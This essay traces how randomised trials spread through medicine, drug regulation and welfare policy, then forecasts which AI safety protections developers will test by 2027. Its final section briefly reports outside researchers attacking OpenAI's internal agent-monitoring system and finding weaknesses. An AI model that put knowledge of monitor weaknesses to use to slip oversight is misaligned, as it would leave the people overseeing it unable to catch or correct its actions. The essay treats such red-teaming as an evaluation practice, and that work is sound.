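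Long before the 1948 streptomycin trial, doctors formed comparison groups by giving a treatment to every other patient (Chalmers, 2010, *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation*). But a doctor who knows the next patient will get the treatment can decide whether to admit somebody frail. In an MRC pneumonia trial of the early 1930s, the two groups differed so much in size that doctors had clearly not kept to the rule. For the streptomycin trial, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill put each assignment in a sealed envelope, which a central office opened only after accepting the patient.

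The shortage made the control group easier to defend, because the MRC couldn't have treated everyone anyway. Hill argued that it would be unethical to use such a scarce drug without finding out how much it helped. The control patients also benefited by getting a hospital bed sooner than they otherwise would have.

Scarcity justified leaving some patients untreated, and Yoshioka (1998), in *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin*, suggests that public pressure made it attractive to choose them at random. Patients and their doctors flooded the government with requests for the drug, and random assignment meant that the MRC's doctors didn't have to decide which patients would get a drug that might save their lives. When a senior physician caught tuberculosis, the MRC found streptomycin for him outside the trial to avoid making an exception within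 it. In the United States, where doctors could soon prescribe the drug freely, researchers had more trouble keeping their control groups.

The shortage ended, but British researchers kept running trials. Crofton writes that for many of those involved, randomised trials "became a way of life". In 1960 Scottish doctors published a trial of bed rest, long prescribed for tuberculosis, and found no evidence that it helped. According to *As Depressing As It Was Predictable*, the MRC began planning randomised trials of cancer treatments in 1957, encouraged by the publicity it had gained from streptomycin. No law required these trials, but the MRC had money, prestige and central control, and no product to sell.

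### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Until 1962, drug companies had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices, wanted a bill that would lower them and give the FDA more power, but it lacked support.

Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sleeping pill sold in many other countries, had caused severe limb deformities in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by insisting on better evidence of its safety. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits this near disaster with helping to pass the pending bill. According to *Orphans in the Market*, Congress removed most of the provisions to increase price competition but kept the requirement for rigorous trials.

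The new law did not closely match the disaster that prompted it. Thalidomide helped people sleep, so it could have passed an effectiveness trial. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, which is critical of the FDA, points out that the agency already had authority over safety and that the law's main changes concerned effectiveness. Experts had begun urging Kefauver's committee to require controlled trials before the scandal. One of them, the paediatrician Charles May, testified that doctors had kept using leeches for hundreds of years because they trusted clinical impressions. When the scandal gave Congress a reason to act quickly, a bill that required trials was ready.

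The 1962 amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, which they defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The Senate committee had considered judging a claim by whether most experts accepted it, but decided against this because experts often disagree about drugs. Approval therefore depended on whether a company had good trials, whatever most experts thought of the drug.

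The FDA later spelled out what a well-controlled investigation needed, including a written plan, steps to reduce bias and one of four kinds of comparison. One of the four was a comparison with earlier patients, so the rules required a control group but not always random assignment.

### The fight over drugs already on sale

The drug makers' trade association had told Congress that it supported requiring proof of effectiveness for new drugs. But the amendments also applied to thousands of drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 for safety alone, and the industry resisted that part for years. Unlike a company hoping for a good result with a new drug, a company with an old one could lose sales it already had.

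In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review these drugs. Thirty panels of six experts examined some 4,000 products from 237 companies. They found that 70% of the companies' roughly 16,500 claims lacked substantial evidence, and that only 434 drugs had enough evidence for every use claimed (U.S. Supreme Court, *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.*, 1973).

Companies could respond to these first judgements by submitting more data or running new trials. By 1984, about 2,225 of some 3,400 products had been found effective for at least one use, according to a 2016 FDA letter to Congress quoted in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016). According to an FDA history, about one-third were found ineffective. The share of failed claims is much higher than the share of failed drugs partly because a drug with four advertised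 uses and good evidence for only one still counts as effective. "Ineffective" here means that the company could not produce adequate evidence, so some of those drugs may have worked.

The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association sued when the FDA issued its rules on controlled investigations in 1969. A federal court in Delaware struck them down because the agency had not invited comments first. When the FDA invited comments, the association agreed the criteria were scientifically sound for new drugs. But it wanted a lower standard for old ones, based on clinical experience, and more time to test them. It also said testing most of them would waste the limited supply of qualified researchers. The court upheld the revised rules in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970).

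The Supreme Court case concerned Lutrexin, a drug for preventing miscarriage and premature labour that the FDA had cleared in 1953. When the expert panel asked for evidence that it worked, the manufacturer sent a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The Court decided that the company had later submitted enough evidence to deserve a hearing. But it called doctors' impressions "treacherous", "no matter how fervently held", and ruled that the FDA could refuse a hearing to any company that had no controlled studies.

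A company with a doubtful old drug could still profit from delay, because it could keep selling the drug for as long as the dispute lasted. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists six proceedings that remain open, most of them with docket numbers from the 1970s, and the drugs may stay on sale until the FDA decides. But a company earned nothing from a new drug until it had finished the trials, so it had a strong reason to finish them.

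### Surgery and medical devices

Surgeons work in the same hospitals as other doctors and learn the same science, but in the United States they don't need a regulator's approval to try a new operation. Two small British audits from the 1990s suggest how much less surgeons relied on trials than other doctors did. *Inpatient general medicine is evidence based* (Ellis and colleagues, 1995) found that randomised trials supported the main treatment of 53% of 109 patients on a general medical ward. *Surgical practice is evidence based* (Howes and colleagues, 1997) found the same for 24% of 100 surgical patients. Howes and colleagues judged that most of the other surgical patients had treatments supported by other convincing evidence, so the gap partly reflects operations whose benefit is obvious.

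When surgeons test an operation against a sham operation, as Leonard Cobb did for angina, the results are often disappointing. *Use of placebo controls in the evaluation of surgery* (Wartolowska et al., 2014) reviewed 53 such trials. In 27 of them, the real operation did no better than the sham.

Medical devices are a closer comparison because companies make and sell them. A 1976 law requires evidence that the riskiest devices work, but it lets the FDA accept weaker evidence than controlled trials, including well-documented case histories. For most other devices that need FDA review, the manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Strength of Study Evidence Examined by the FDA* (Dhruva, Bero and Redberg, 2009) reviewed 123 studies behind the approval of high-risk heart devices and found that 27% were randomised. *Clinical Trial Evidence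 Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Downing and colleagues, 2014) found that 89% of the main trials for new drugs approved between 2005 and 2012 were randomised.

The law explains only part of the difference. A fake pacemaker operation is much harder to justify than a placebo pill. Surgical results depend on the surgeon's skill, and manufacturers often change a device before a long trial would finish. Usually nobody owns an operation, so no company would profit from paying for a trial of it.

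Comparing different uses of the same drugs avoids some of these problems. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, American doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called *off-label* prescribing. The drugs and doctors are the same, but the law doesn't require trials for the off-label uses. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* that 73% of off-label prescriptions in 2001 had little or no scientific support. This comparison has its own bias, because companies seek approval for the uses they expect to do well in trials.

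A 1976 German law also required proof that medicines worked. *60 years of Cimicifuga racemosa medicinal products*, a history of research on a herbal remedy, reports that randomised trials of many products followed in the 1980s. These trials went ahead despite a 1978 cover of the magazine *Der Spiegel* that denounced experiments on humans in German hospitals.

Although none of these comparisons is an experiment, they have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion. The law is probably the main reason that nearly every new drug has now been tested in a randomised trial. But the MRC had shown that trials could begin without the law, and surgeons have run many good ones without it.

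### The trials that companies left out

The 1962 amendments made companies show their trials to the FDA, but companies could still choose which ones to show doctors. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, with what medical journals had published.

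| FDA's view of the result | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In published reports, 94% of the antidepressant trials appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The reports also made the drugs' average benefit look 32% larger than it was in the FDA's files. The drugs still did better than a placebo when Turner's team counted every trial.

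Hidden failures matter because a company can keep running trials until some succeed. The FDA has usually wanted two successful trials. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help in any one trial, so the chance that it succeeds in two trials out of two is 1 in 1,600. If the company runs ten trials, the chance that at least two succeed is about 1 in 40. Readers who see only the two successes can't tell which of these happened, so they need to know how many trials the company started.

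A public register of trials can supply that number. A 1997 American law led to the creation of one, ClinicalTrials.gov, and required researchers to list trials of treatments for serious diseases, but many did not. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed trials in which its antidepressant Paxil did not help children. The company denied this, but settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to post its trial results online.

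In September 2004, the editors of a group of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish a trial that began after June 2005 unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Older trials had until September 13, 2005 to register. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) reported in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the number of registered trials rose 73% in those months, from 13,153 to 22,714. This is a before-and-after comparison, but it is hard to think of anything else that would have caused such a large rise around the editors' deadline.

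Registration shows that a trial exists, but not what it found. A 2007 American law therefore required the sponsors of most drug and device trials to post their results publicly, usually within a year of finishing, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report between March 2018 and September 2019. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. Drug and device companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law.

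Even so, publication has improved. When Turner and colleagues (2022) repeated their study with four newer antidepressants, companies had openly published seven of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, compared with three of 36 in the original study. The fall in successful heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin found may be another benefit of registration.

### Someone else to watch the results

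Doctors who see a trial's results as they come in may stop sending patients to the control group if they notice that treated patients are doing better. Crofton learned how the streptomycin trial was going from its coordinator and could see the difference between the two groups on the wards. Doctors who aren't allowed to see the results may fear that patients are dying unnecessarily.

In the 1960s, organisers of large American trials began giving this job to a *data monitoring board*, a committee of outside experts who see the results during the trial, while the doctors treating the patients do not. One of the first oversaw the Coronary Drug Project, a government-funded trial that compared several drugs with a placebo in 8,341 men who had had heart attacks. Researchers dropped two doses of oestrogen and a thyroid drug early because these treatments seemed to be doing harm. Another drug, clofibrate,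 looked significantly better than the placebo several times in the early years, but by the end the death rates were almost the same. If the board had acted on the first encouraging result, doctors might have prescribed clofibrate for years in the belief that it saved lives.

*Randomized Clinical Trial of Thrice-Weekly 4-Month Moxifloxacin or Gatifloxacin Containing Regimens* describes a more recent case, in which researchers planned to give 1,200 tuberculosis patients either the standard treatment or one of two new ones. Their board recommended ending one of the new treatments in February 2006 and the other that October, because the disease was returning more often than in the control group. By then the researchers had admitted only 429 patients. Without the control group, nobody could have been sure that the new treatments were worse.

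A monitoring board makes it easier for doctors to agree to a trial, because they can enrol patients knowing that somebody will intervene if one group does much worse. But the sponsor usually chooses and pays the board's members, and the board can only watch the outcomes the trial measures.

### What companies still control

The company that profits from a drug usually still designs its trials. It can compare the drug with a weak competitor, or give the competitor at an unhelpful dose. Heres and colleagues (2006) looked at manufacturer-sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs, and in 90% of them the reported result favoured the sponsor's drug. The paper's title begins *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, and these three results cannot all be true for the same patients and doses.

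Companies can also satisfy the FDA with a proxy measure, as the makers of the heart drugs tested in CAST did. And researchers don't always report the outcomes they registered. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their original plans and found that only nine had reported their outcomes correctly.

### Which pressures changed the most

The most effective measure was requiring a trial before a drug could be sold. It worked on companies that would have preferred not to test, and they bore the cost of any delay. It was much less effective for drugs already on sale, because companies could keep earning from them while they argued.

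The journal editors' rule probably comes next. The editors had no legal power, but researchers and companies wanted to publish in their journals, so the rule changed behaviour within months. It doesn't affect a company that is happy to leave a trial unpublished. The 2007 reporting law covers those companies too, but it relies on punishing them after they fail to report, and regulators were slow to do so.

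Persuasion within the profession seems weaker still, though it came first. Undark's *Are Evidence-Based Medicine and Public Health Incompatible?* describes a movement, launched in 1992, that urged doctors to rely on published research rather than on their seniors' experience. Younger doctors at Oxford enjoyed its irreverence, while some senior ones took offense. The movement changed medicine worldwide but had less success in public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its leaders complained that governments ran too few trials of measures such as mask mandates, and public health experts answered that such trials were often impractical.

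This ranking is based on history rather than experiments, and the levers reinforced one another. Congress could demand controlled trials in 1962 partly because researchers such as Hill had already shown how to run them. The thalidomide and Paxil scandals mattered mainly for timing, because they drew attention to reforms that other people had already worked out.

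## How social policy came to accept random assignment

American welfare agencies took part in large randomised trials from the 1970s onward, even though no regulator makes a government test a job-training program before launching it, the way the FDA makes drug companies test new drugs. Gueron, who helped run MDRC throughout, has written an account that favours MDRC's side but is frank about the tactics MDRC used.

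In the 1970s, studies of welfare programs usually ended with experts arguing about methods, and many people concluded that such research was just another form of advocacy. Economists and psychologists knew about random assignment, but most thought it belonged in the laboratory.

### Money with a lottery attached

In 1975 MDRC began the National Supported Work Demonstration, which offered a year of structured, paid work to people who had trouble finding jobs. Mitchell Sviridoff of the Ford Foundation had wanted to see whether a program that looked promising in one place would work elsewhere. Two economists on the advisory committee, Robert Solow and Robert Lampman, insisted on random assignment because they expected small effects at best and wanted a design that could detect them.

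Community organisations would run the program, and their staff hated the idea of turning away people they thought deserved help. Skeptics compared random assignment to asking a doctor to deny a patient a known cure. Ten sites still agreed, mainly because they could receive generous funding for a new program only if they let a lottery decide who got in. MDRC also argued that the program had few places and would not otherwise exist, so the lottery took nothing away from anyone. Austin Bradford Hill had defended the streptomycin trial in much the same way. The sites were small enough to attract little press attention, and staff complaints soon faded as the lottery became routine.

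About two years after the lottery, MDRC compared how many people in each group had worked recently:

| Group | Employed, program group | Employed, control group | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mothers on welfare | 49.1% | 40.6% | 8.5 |
| Former addicts | 56.5% | 53.0% | 3.5 |
| Former prisoners | 56.5% | 53.3% | 3.2 |
| Young school dropouts | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0.0 |

The mothers gained the most from the program, because fewer of them found work without it. The planners had expected it to help them least, because they had children to look after and would lose benefits if they worked, and the first column alone seems to support that expectation. The differences for former addicts and former prisoners could easily be due to chance. An official who judged the program by how many participants had jobs would have kept the young dropouts, whom it didn't help, and perhaps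 dropped the mothers.

The trial had little effect on policy. States had not helped design the program, which was expensive, and federal interest ended when Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election.

### Eight states with little to gain

The Reagan administration wanted people on welfare to work for their benefits, and was so sure this would help that it saw no need to evaluate it rigorously. It also suspected social scientists of advocating for liberal programs and ended most of their funding, and MDRC let go 45% of its staff.

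A 1981 law gave states more freedom to design their own work requirements. With $3.6 million from the Ford Foundation, MDRC proposed to turn these reforms into trials. It had no money to run the programs and no power over the states. It spent two years trying to recruit 30 of them, and eight joined. The trials eventually included 28,500 people. MDRC could not afford to interview that many, so it measured the effects using the states' existing records, which no large social experiment had done before.

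Welfare commissioners at first reacted with disbelief, asking whether a lottery was ethical and whether it would disrupt their offices. MDRC promised to answer questions they cared about, such as whether a reform would save the state money. It explained why counting the people who found jobs would exaggerate a program's success, which some commissioners already suspected. It could also point to an earlier project that had used random assignment in ordinary welfare offices without causing trouble. It offered a subsidised study, the prestige of a Ford Foundation project, and a way to meet a vague federal requirement for an independent assessment.

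MDRC was less candid about the academic debate. Many prominent econometricians believed that statistical adjustments could correct for selection bias without a lottery. MDRC decided to "pretend there was a consensus" for random assignment and assume that commissioners wouldn't follow the argument. Later research supported MDRC's view of the methods. In 1986 and 1987, economists used the Supported Work data to estimate what studies without random assignment would have found. Compared with the trial's own result, these estimates were often wrong.

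People could not opt out of the lottery, because the states wanted to know how the new rules affected everyone who had to follow them. Most welfare advocates did not object, because they considered the work requirements punitive and the control group was excused from both the requirements and the penalties for breaking them.

### Why measuring impact made officials look worse

Suppose two states run the same program for 10,000 people each, and 5,000 in each state find jobs. One state has a control group, which shows that 4,300 of the 5,000 people who found jobs there would have done so anyway. Its officials can claim credit for 700 jobs, while officials in the other state claim 5,000.

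This happened to the states in MDRC's trials. Governors elsewhere boasted that they had moved tens of thousands of people from welfare into work, while the trials typically found gains of five to ten percentage points. Governors of the trial states read about the larger numbers and asked their staff why they couldn't match them. The staff begged MDRC for help defending their results. MDRC spent years explaining the difference between the two kinds of numbers to journalists and congressional staff. By the late 1980s the most important of them understood it, but governors kept using the larger numbers.

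None of the eight states dropped out, and Gueron calls the commissioners the heroes of the story. But these eight had agreed to take part, so their behavior is little guide to what the other 22 would have done. The results also helped, because most of the programs increased employment a little and some saved more in benefits than they cost. Even a commissioner with a modest result could report some success to the governor.

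### The fight in California and Florida

The strongest opposition to random assignment came in California, after senior state officials had asked for a trial. Some legislators and officials had already seen one run smoothly in San Diego when, in late 1985, the state invited MDRC to evaluate its new statewide welfare-to-work program. The program had a projected budget of more than $300 million a year and was meant for 200,000 people, 35,000 of whom were eventually randomly assigned.

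Florida followed in 1989. Earlier studies of its program had not used random assignment and had reached conflicting conclusions. Don Winstead, the official in charge, wanted to escape from "dueling unprovable things". His boss, Gregory Coler, had run a program in Illinois that did badly in a randomised trial. Coler wanted another trial in Florida because he had seen how much Congress and the press trusted the results.

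Unlike the earlier programs, these were supposed to be permanent and serve everyone eligible across the state. They also offered remedial education, so the control group would be denied something desirable as well as spared an obligation. In California, opponents called MDRC's staff Nazis, and a senior legislator threatened to close the study down. Florida newspapers accused the state of treating welfare recipients like guinea pigs and compared the trial to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The Florida legislature nearly banned control groups, and MDRC feared that other states would follow a ban with their own.

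Officials in both states continued to support random assignment. Carl Williams, who ran the California program, said he would not supervise anything so large and complicated without a sound evaluation. In Florida, MDRC and state staff met individually with dozens of legislators and presented endorsements from researchers and public officials. Two expert panels had concluded in 1985 that most job-program studies that lacked random assignment were not credible.

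But a budget shortfall mattered most. Neither state had enough money to serve everyone, so some eligible people would miss out even without a trial. Once the objecting legislators understood this, they saw a lottery as a fair way to choose. The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) learned from the fight and decided never to use a randomised trial to withhold a benefit people were legally entitled to.

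An AI developer could use the same defence for a protection that depends on scarce staff, such as having trained people contact users in crisis.

### A federal rule that came late

From 1962, HHS could exempt states from federal welfare rules so that they could try something new, and it eventually required any state that wanted such a waiver to run a randomised trial. Gueron says this requirement does not explain why there were so many trials, though many people assume it does. HHS and the White House budget office took five years to establish the requirement, and it became firm only in 1992, after the most influential studies.

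By then some governments were asking for trials of their own programs. Canada, Minnesota and the organizers of a Milwaukee project called New Hope all planned to top up low wages so that work would pay better than welfare, and they saw a trial as the way to convince a wider audience. This fits the argument that people who support a doubted program have the most to gain from a test. Other states accepted trials reluctantly, as a condition of getting a waiver.

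Gueron gives much of the credit to persuasion, which was MDRC's own contribution, but federal policy also helped before 1992. The government paid half the cost of state evaluations, with no upper limit, and even the vague early requirement gave MDRC something to offer the states. Still, the history shows that influential trials can come before a firm legal requirement, and that trials can continue after one ends. In 1996 Congress replaced the old welfare program with fixed grants to the states, which no longer needed waivers and could no longer claim matching funds for evaluation. But HHS kept paying for new trials, and states kept joining them.

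### Why schools held out longer

Education researchers resisted for longer. Thomas Cook, who evaluated school reforms, described their reasons in *Sciencephobia*, an Education Next article written shortly before Congress overhauled federal education research in 2002. One review had found random assignment in fewer than 1% of education dissertations and fewer than 1% of studies in the field's main archive. Governors were circulating lists of "best practices" that were probably not based on any randomised trials.

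Many education researchers thought schools were too complicated for a trial, because a reform might work in one school and fail in another. But Cook noticed that the same researchers confidently claimed that small schools were better than large ones, or that homework raised achievement. Others said that rigorous evaluation had been tried in the 1970s and had failed. But the studies they criticised most did not use random assignment. Cook knew of only three randomised trials of education reforms from that period, and the only one in primary or secondary schools involved 12 children.

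Education researchers also said that schools would never agree to a lottery, but researchers from psychology and public health routinely assigned schools or classrooms at random to test programs against smoking, drugs and violence. Cook therefore blamed the lack of such trials in education research on the researchers' training and their funders' priorities. Medical and public-health researchers learned to run trials as students, and their funders and journal editors expected trials.

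Cook acknowledged the practical difficulties of running trials in schools. Schools sometimes left a trial when a new principal arrived. In one of Cook's studies in Maryland, the principal of a school with the reform was married to a teacher at a control school, and the two discussed their work at home. If a control school copies the reform, the trial will understate the reform's effect.

Cook hoped to win education researchers over, but pointed out that Congress could bypass them by requiring trials and paying outside research firms to run the studies. Congress soon did something like this. In 2002 it created the Institute of Education Sciences, part of the Department of Education, to give teachers and policymakers scientific evidence about what works. The institute had a small staff and relied heavily on contractors for its large evaluations.

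### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, announced it had cancelled 89 of the institute's contracts, worth $881 million. According to FutureEd's *To Save Money, DOGE Slashes Evaluations of Federal Education Spending*, the savings were probably much smaller, because the government had already paid for much of the work. One contract listed at $19 million was actually for $14 million, and six of its seven years had passed.

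The cancelled projects included an 11-year study, about half finished, of how to help young people with disabilities find work or continue their education. It was due to give more than 1,000 of them extra teaching and support in 2025 and 2026. Some contracts required researchers to delete their data when the work ended, so a later government could not simply resume the projects. A department spokeswoman called the cancelled contracts examples of "waste, fraud and abuse". The department described three wasteful expenses but did not say which contracts they came from.

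In December 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Institute of Education Sciences*, a report on the Education Department's research institute. GAO counted 108 cancelled contracts and found that the institute had lost 170 of its 192 staff. The department had decided that 20 people were enough to meet the institute's legal duties, but GAO found no analysis to support that number. The institute began hiring again in September 2025, and at least seven of its first nine recruits were people it had laid off. *Layoffs Put Education Department's Research Arm "At Risk"* (Blake, 2026) quotes a department spokesperson, who replied that the GAO report ignored "the bigger picture".

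Foreign-aid research also lost funding. On February 26, 2025, the government cancelled thousands of contracts at its aid agency, USAID, including some with researchers and offices of J-PAL, a network that runs trials of anti-poverty programs (J-PAL's *Reflecting on the end of USAID*). USAID also lost Development Innovation Ventures, a unit that paid for many randomised trials and had supported more than 300 innovations in 54 countries since 2010, according to Devex's *New fund revives USAID's 'discovery engine' outside of government*. Two private donors gave $48 million to revive the unit as a charity. Fortune (2026) reported that the charity hoped to give out $25 million a year, a little more than half the unit's former budget.

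Some of the old evidence also nearly disappeared when USAID's online library of evaluations went offline. A high-school student, Ketevan Gallagher, had already downloaded more than 4,000 of the evaluations for a machine-learning project. *Before reimagining development data, remember what we've learned* (Custer, Burgess et al., 2026) describes how the research group AidData used Gallagher's collection to build a free public archive of about 4,500 reports.

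Trials in education and foreign aid depended much more on public funding than drug trials did, so a hostile administration could stop many of them within weeks.

### Do officials use the results?

The welfare trials seem to have influenced policy. Ron Haskins, a senior Republican congressional aide at the time, called them "the best story I know of how research influenced policy". For instance, trials found that pushing people to take a job right away raised employment more than sending them to basic education classes, and many states changed their programs. But Gueron acknowledges that politics and values mattered much more than evidence, and that the welfare laws of 1988 and 1996 went well beyond the findings. Modest gains encouraged Congress to spend more on welfare-to-work programs in 1988, but by 1996 some politicians took similar gains as proof that welfare needed drastic change.

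*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, on whether evidence changes what officials do. In one, 764 officials, most of them mayors, could give up tickets in a prize draw to learn the results of a study on early-childhood programs. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they gave up more when the study was larger. Most changed their beliefs after seeing the results, but about a quarter did not.

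The other experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention attended by 1,818 mayors, researchers invited a random half to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters, which had increased payment in trials. About 38% of the invited mayors came. One to two years later, 32% of the municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the session had raised the rate by ten percentage points, or about four points when averaged over all the invited mayors. But the letters were cheap and simple, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that recommending them without presenting the evidence might have worked as well.

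American cities made less use of trials they had run themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials in which 30 cities tested letters, emails and similar messages, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. City staff had helped design the messages, which cost little to send, but the cities adopted them after only 27% of the trials.

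| Trials | Later used by the city |
|---|---|
| The message had no benefit or did harm | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| It seemed to help, but this could be chance | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| It clearly helped | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| It changed a message the city already sent | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| It was a new message | 6 of 52 (12%) |

Cities were hardly more likely to use a message that clearly worked than one that didn't. DellaVigna and colleagues report that experts had predicted cities would adopt 47% of the clear successes and 11% of the messages with no benefit. With only 73 trials, the true effect of the evidence could still be fairly large, perhaps as much as 25 percentage points. But whether the city already sent a similar message clearly mattered much more. Staff could easily reword an existing letter, but somebody had to arrange for a new one to go out every month.

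City staff who said they remembered the results were right in 14 of 15 cases, so forgetfulness doesn't seem to explain why cities failed to adopt some messages that worked. City employees said support from their leaders would help them adopt successful messages more than money or training would, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful. If the cities had used every message that worked, the outcomes they wanted, such as paid bills, would have risen by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the actual gain was about 0.9 points.

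A trial can also persuade a government to end a program. In the Indian state of Karnataka, researchers tested a fingerprint system for recording whether health workers came to work. Attendance did not improve among doctors, though it did among other medical staff. The government ended the program, and J-PAL says this saved millions of dollars. But the trial also found a large increase in babies' birth weight, so the decision may have depended on which outcome officials cared about.

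### What the critics object to

Some critics think trials in social policy are usually too weak to deserve their reputation. An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review draws on interviews with charity managers, funders and evaluators. It cites a leading advocate of randomised trials who estimated that more than 90% of the trials he saw had a flaw that made them useless for policy. Many had too few participants. In others, people in the control group got similar help elsewhere, which made the program look less effective than it was. A charity can lose its funding after a trial like this, even if its program works.

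Trials of programs to prevent rare harms may need even more participants than the article suggests. It gives the example of shootings that involve 1 in 200 teenagers in a neighbourhood, and warns that a trial of a prevention program would need more than 1,000 teenagers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a program had halved that rate, a trial would need about 9,400 in each group. This is a good argument against small trials of rare harms, but a weaker one for the article's preferred alternative, continuous learning within the organisation, which often can't show what would have happened without the program.

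Moss objects that researchers study whatever they can randomise. In Kenya, researchers helped randomly chosen poor households connect to the electricity grid and found little benefit after two or three years. Some readers concluded that electricity does little for development. Moss thinks that reliable power for businesses matters much more, but no business would agree to blackouts for a study.

Lant Pritchett, who modelled why advocates avoid rigorous tests, also doubts that more trials will lead to better policy. In *Using "Random" Right* (Center for Global Development, 2015), he adds that organisations often welcome trials that help them make their own decisions, even if they resist trials that help a funder judge them. Trials of the first kind can be quick and cheap. The same evaluator can't easily run both kinds, because staff will not speak openly about their problems to somebody who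 might end their funding.

People who promote trials recognise this difficulty. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Organizational Challenges of Impact Evaluation* (2016) says that the main obstacle for most organisations is resistance, from inside or outside, rather than technical problems such as sample size. Dean Karlan, formerly USAID's chief economist, said in Statecraft's *How to Fix Foreign Aid* that rigorous evaluations done only for accountability can discourage people from taking risks. He would rather use audits to check whether an organisation delivered what it promised, and save trials for questions whose answers other people can use.

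California and Florida are partial exceptions to Pritchett's rule, because officials there asked outsiders to judge their own programs and defended the trials when they were attacked. Many organisations lack the reasons these officials had for doing so. California's officials had already seen a trial go well, and Florida's program was losing credibility because of years of conflicting studies.

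## Which tests AI developers are likely to run, and what could widen them

Florida's welfare officials wanted a trial because people doubted their program, and drug companies run trials because they can't sell a new drug without them. If AI developers respond to similar incentives, outsiders should be able to predict which protections they will test. A published controlled test is most likely when researchers can switch the protection on and off on a copy of the model, and when the harm is common enough to measure. It also helps if a *null result*, a finding of no effect, wouldn't embarrass anyone powerful, and if somebody outside the company can insist on proof.

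| Intervention | What a test would assign | How common the harm is | Who a null result would embarrass | Who outside wants proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal filters | A request or an account | Harmful requests are common, catastrophes extremely rare | Leaders who relied on the filter to justify a release | Governments worried about weapons and hacking |
| Alignment training | A training run, or its last stage | Common in tests built to provoke it, rare in ordinary use | The research team, mildly | Outside assessors |
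| Monitoring of agents | An agent's task | Rare, but testers can stage it | The security team | Business customers, outside assessors |
| Protections for minors | A teenager's account or a family | Late-night use is common, grave harm rare | Leaders and lawyers | Parents, states, juries |
| Crisis replies | A user | Rare overall, much more common among users who mention suicide | Leaders and lawyers | Families, clinicians, juries |
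| Company-wide safety frameworks | A whole company | The catastrophes they target have not happened | Leaders and the board | Governments |

Many of the people in the last column can't demand evidence from a developer. A business customer can refuse to buy an AI agent until the supplier shows that its defences work, but parents usually can't tell whether a protection works, and a jury gives its verdict years after the product's release. A good test of protections for minors and people in crisis needs real users, and nobody can hold up a release by demanding the result, so these protections are the least likely to get a good public test.

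### Forecasts for 2027

The next table gives the chance that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI will publish each kind of test by the end of 2027. The figures are judgements, not calculations. To count, a test must concern a model or product the company offers at the time, and the company must publish numbers for both groups. A live trial must also randomly assign users or real agent tasks and measure a harm or a behaviour closely linked to one.

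| Intervention | With-and-without test on copies of a model | Randomised trial in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal filters | 90% | 10% |
| Alignment training (a single method, not all of it) | 50% | 5% |
| Monitoring of agents | 85% | 20% |
| Protections for minors | 60% | 15% |
| Crisis replies | 85% | 15% |
| Company-wide safety frameworks | Not possible | Under 1% |

The estimated chance of seeing at least one of the five possible live trials is 40%. It would be about 50% if the trials were independent, but a company willing to publish one is probably willing to publish another, so the trials are likely to appear together or not at all.

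The record so far mostly fits this pattern. For crisis replies, Anthropic published results with and without its system prompt, but only for simulated users. For refusal filters, it published hacking results for Mythos with the safeguards off, but not the matching results for Fable. Outsiders have tested monitoring directly. METR reported in October 2026 that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. For minors, OpenAI has said only that its newest model applies age limits more consistently than the last one. Nobody has run a controlled test of a whole framework.

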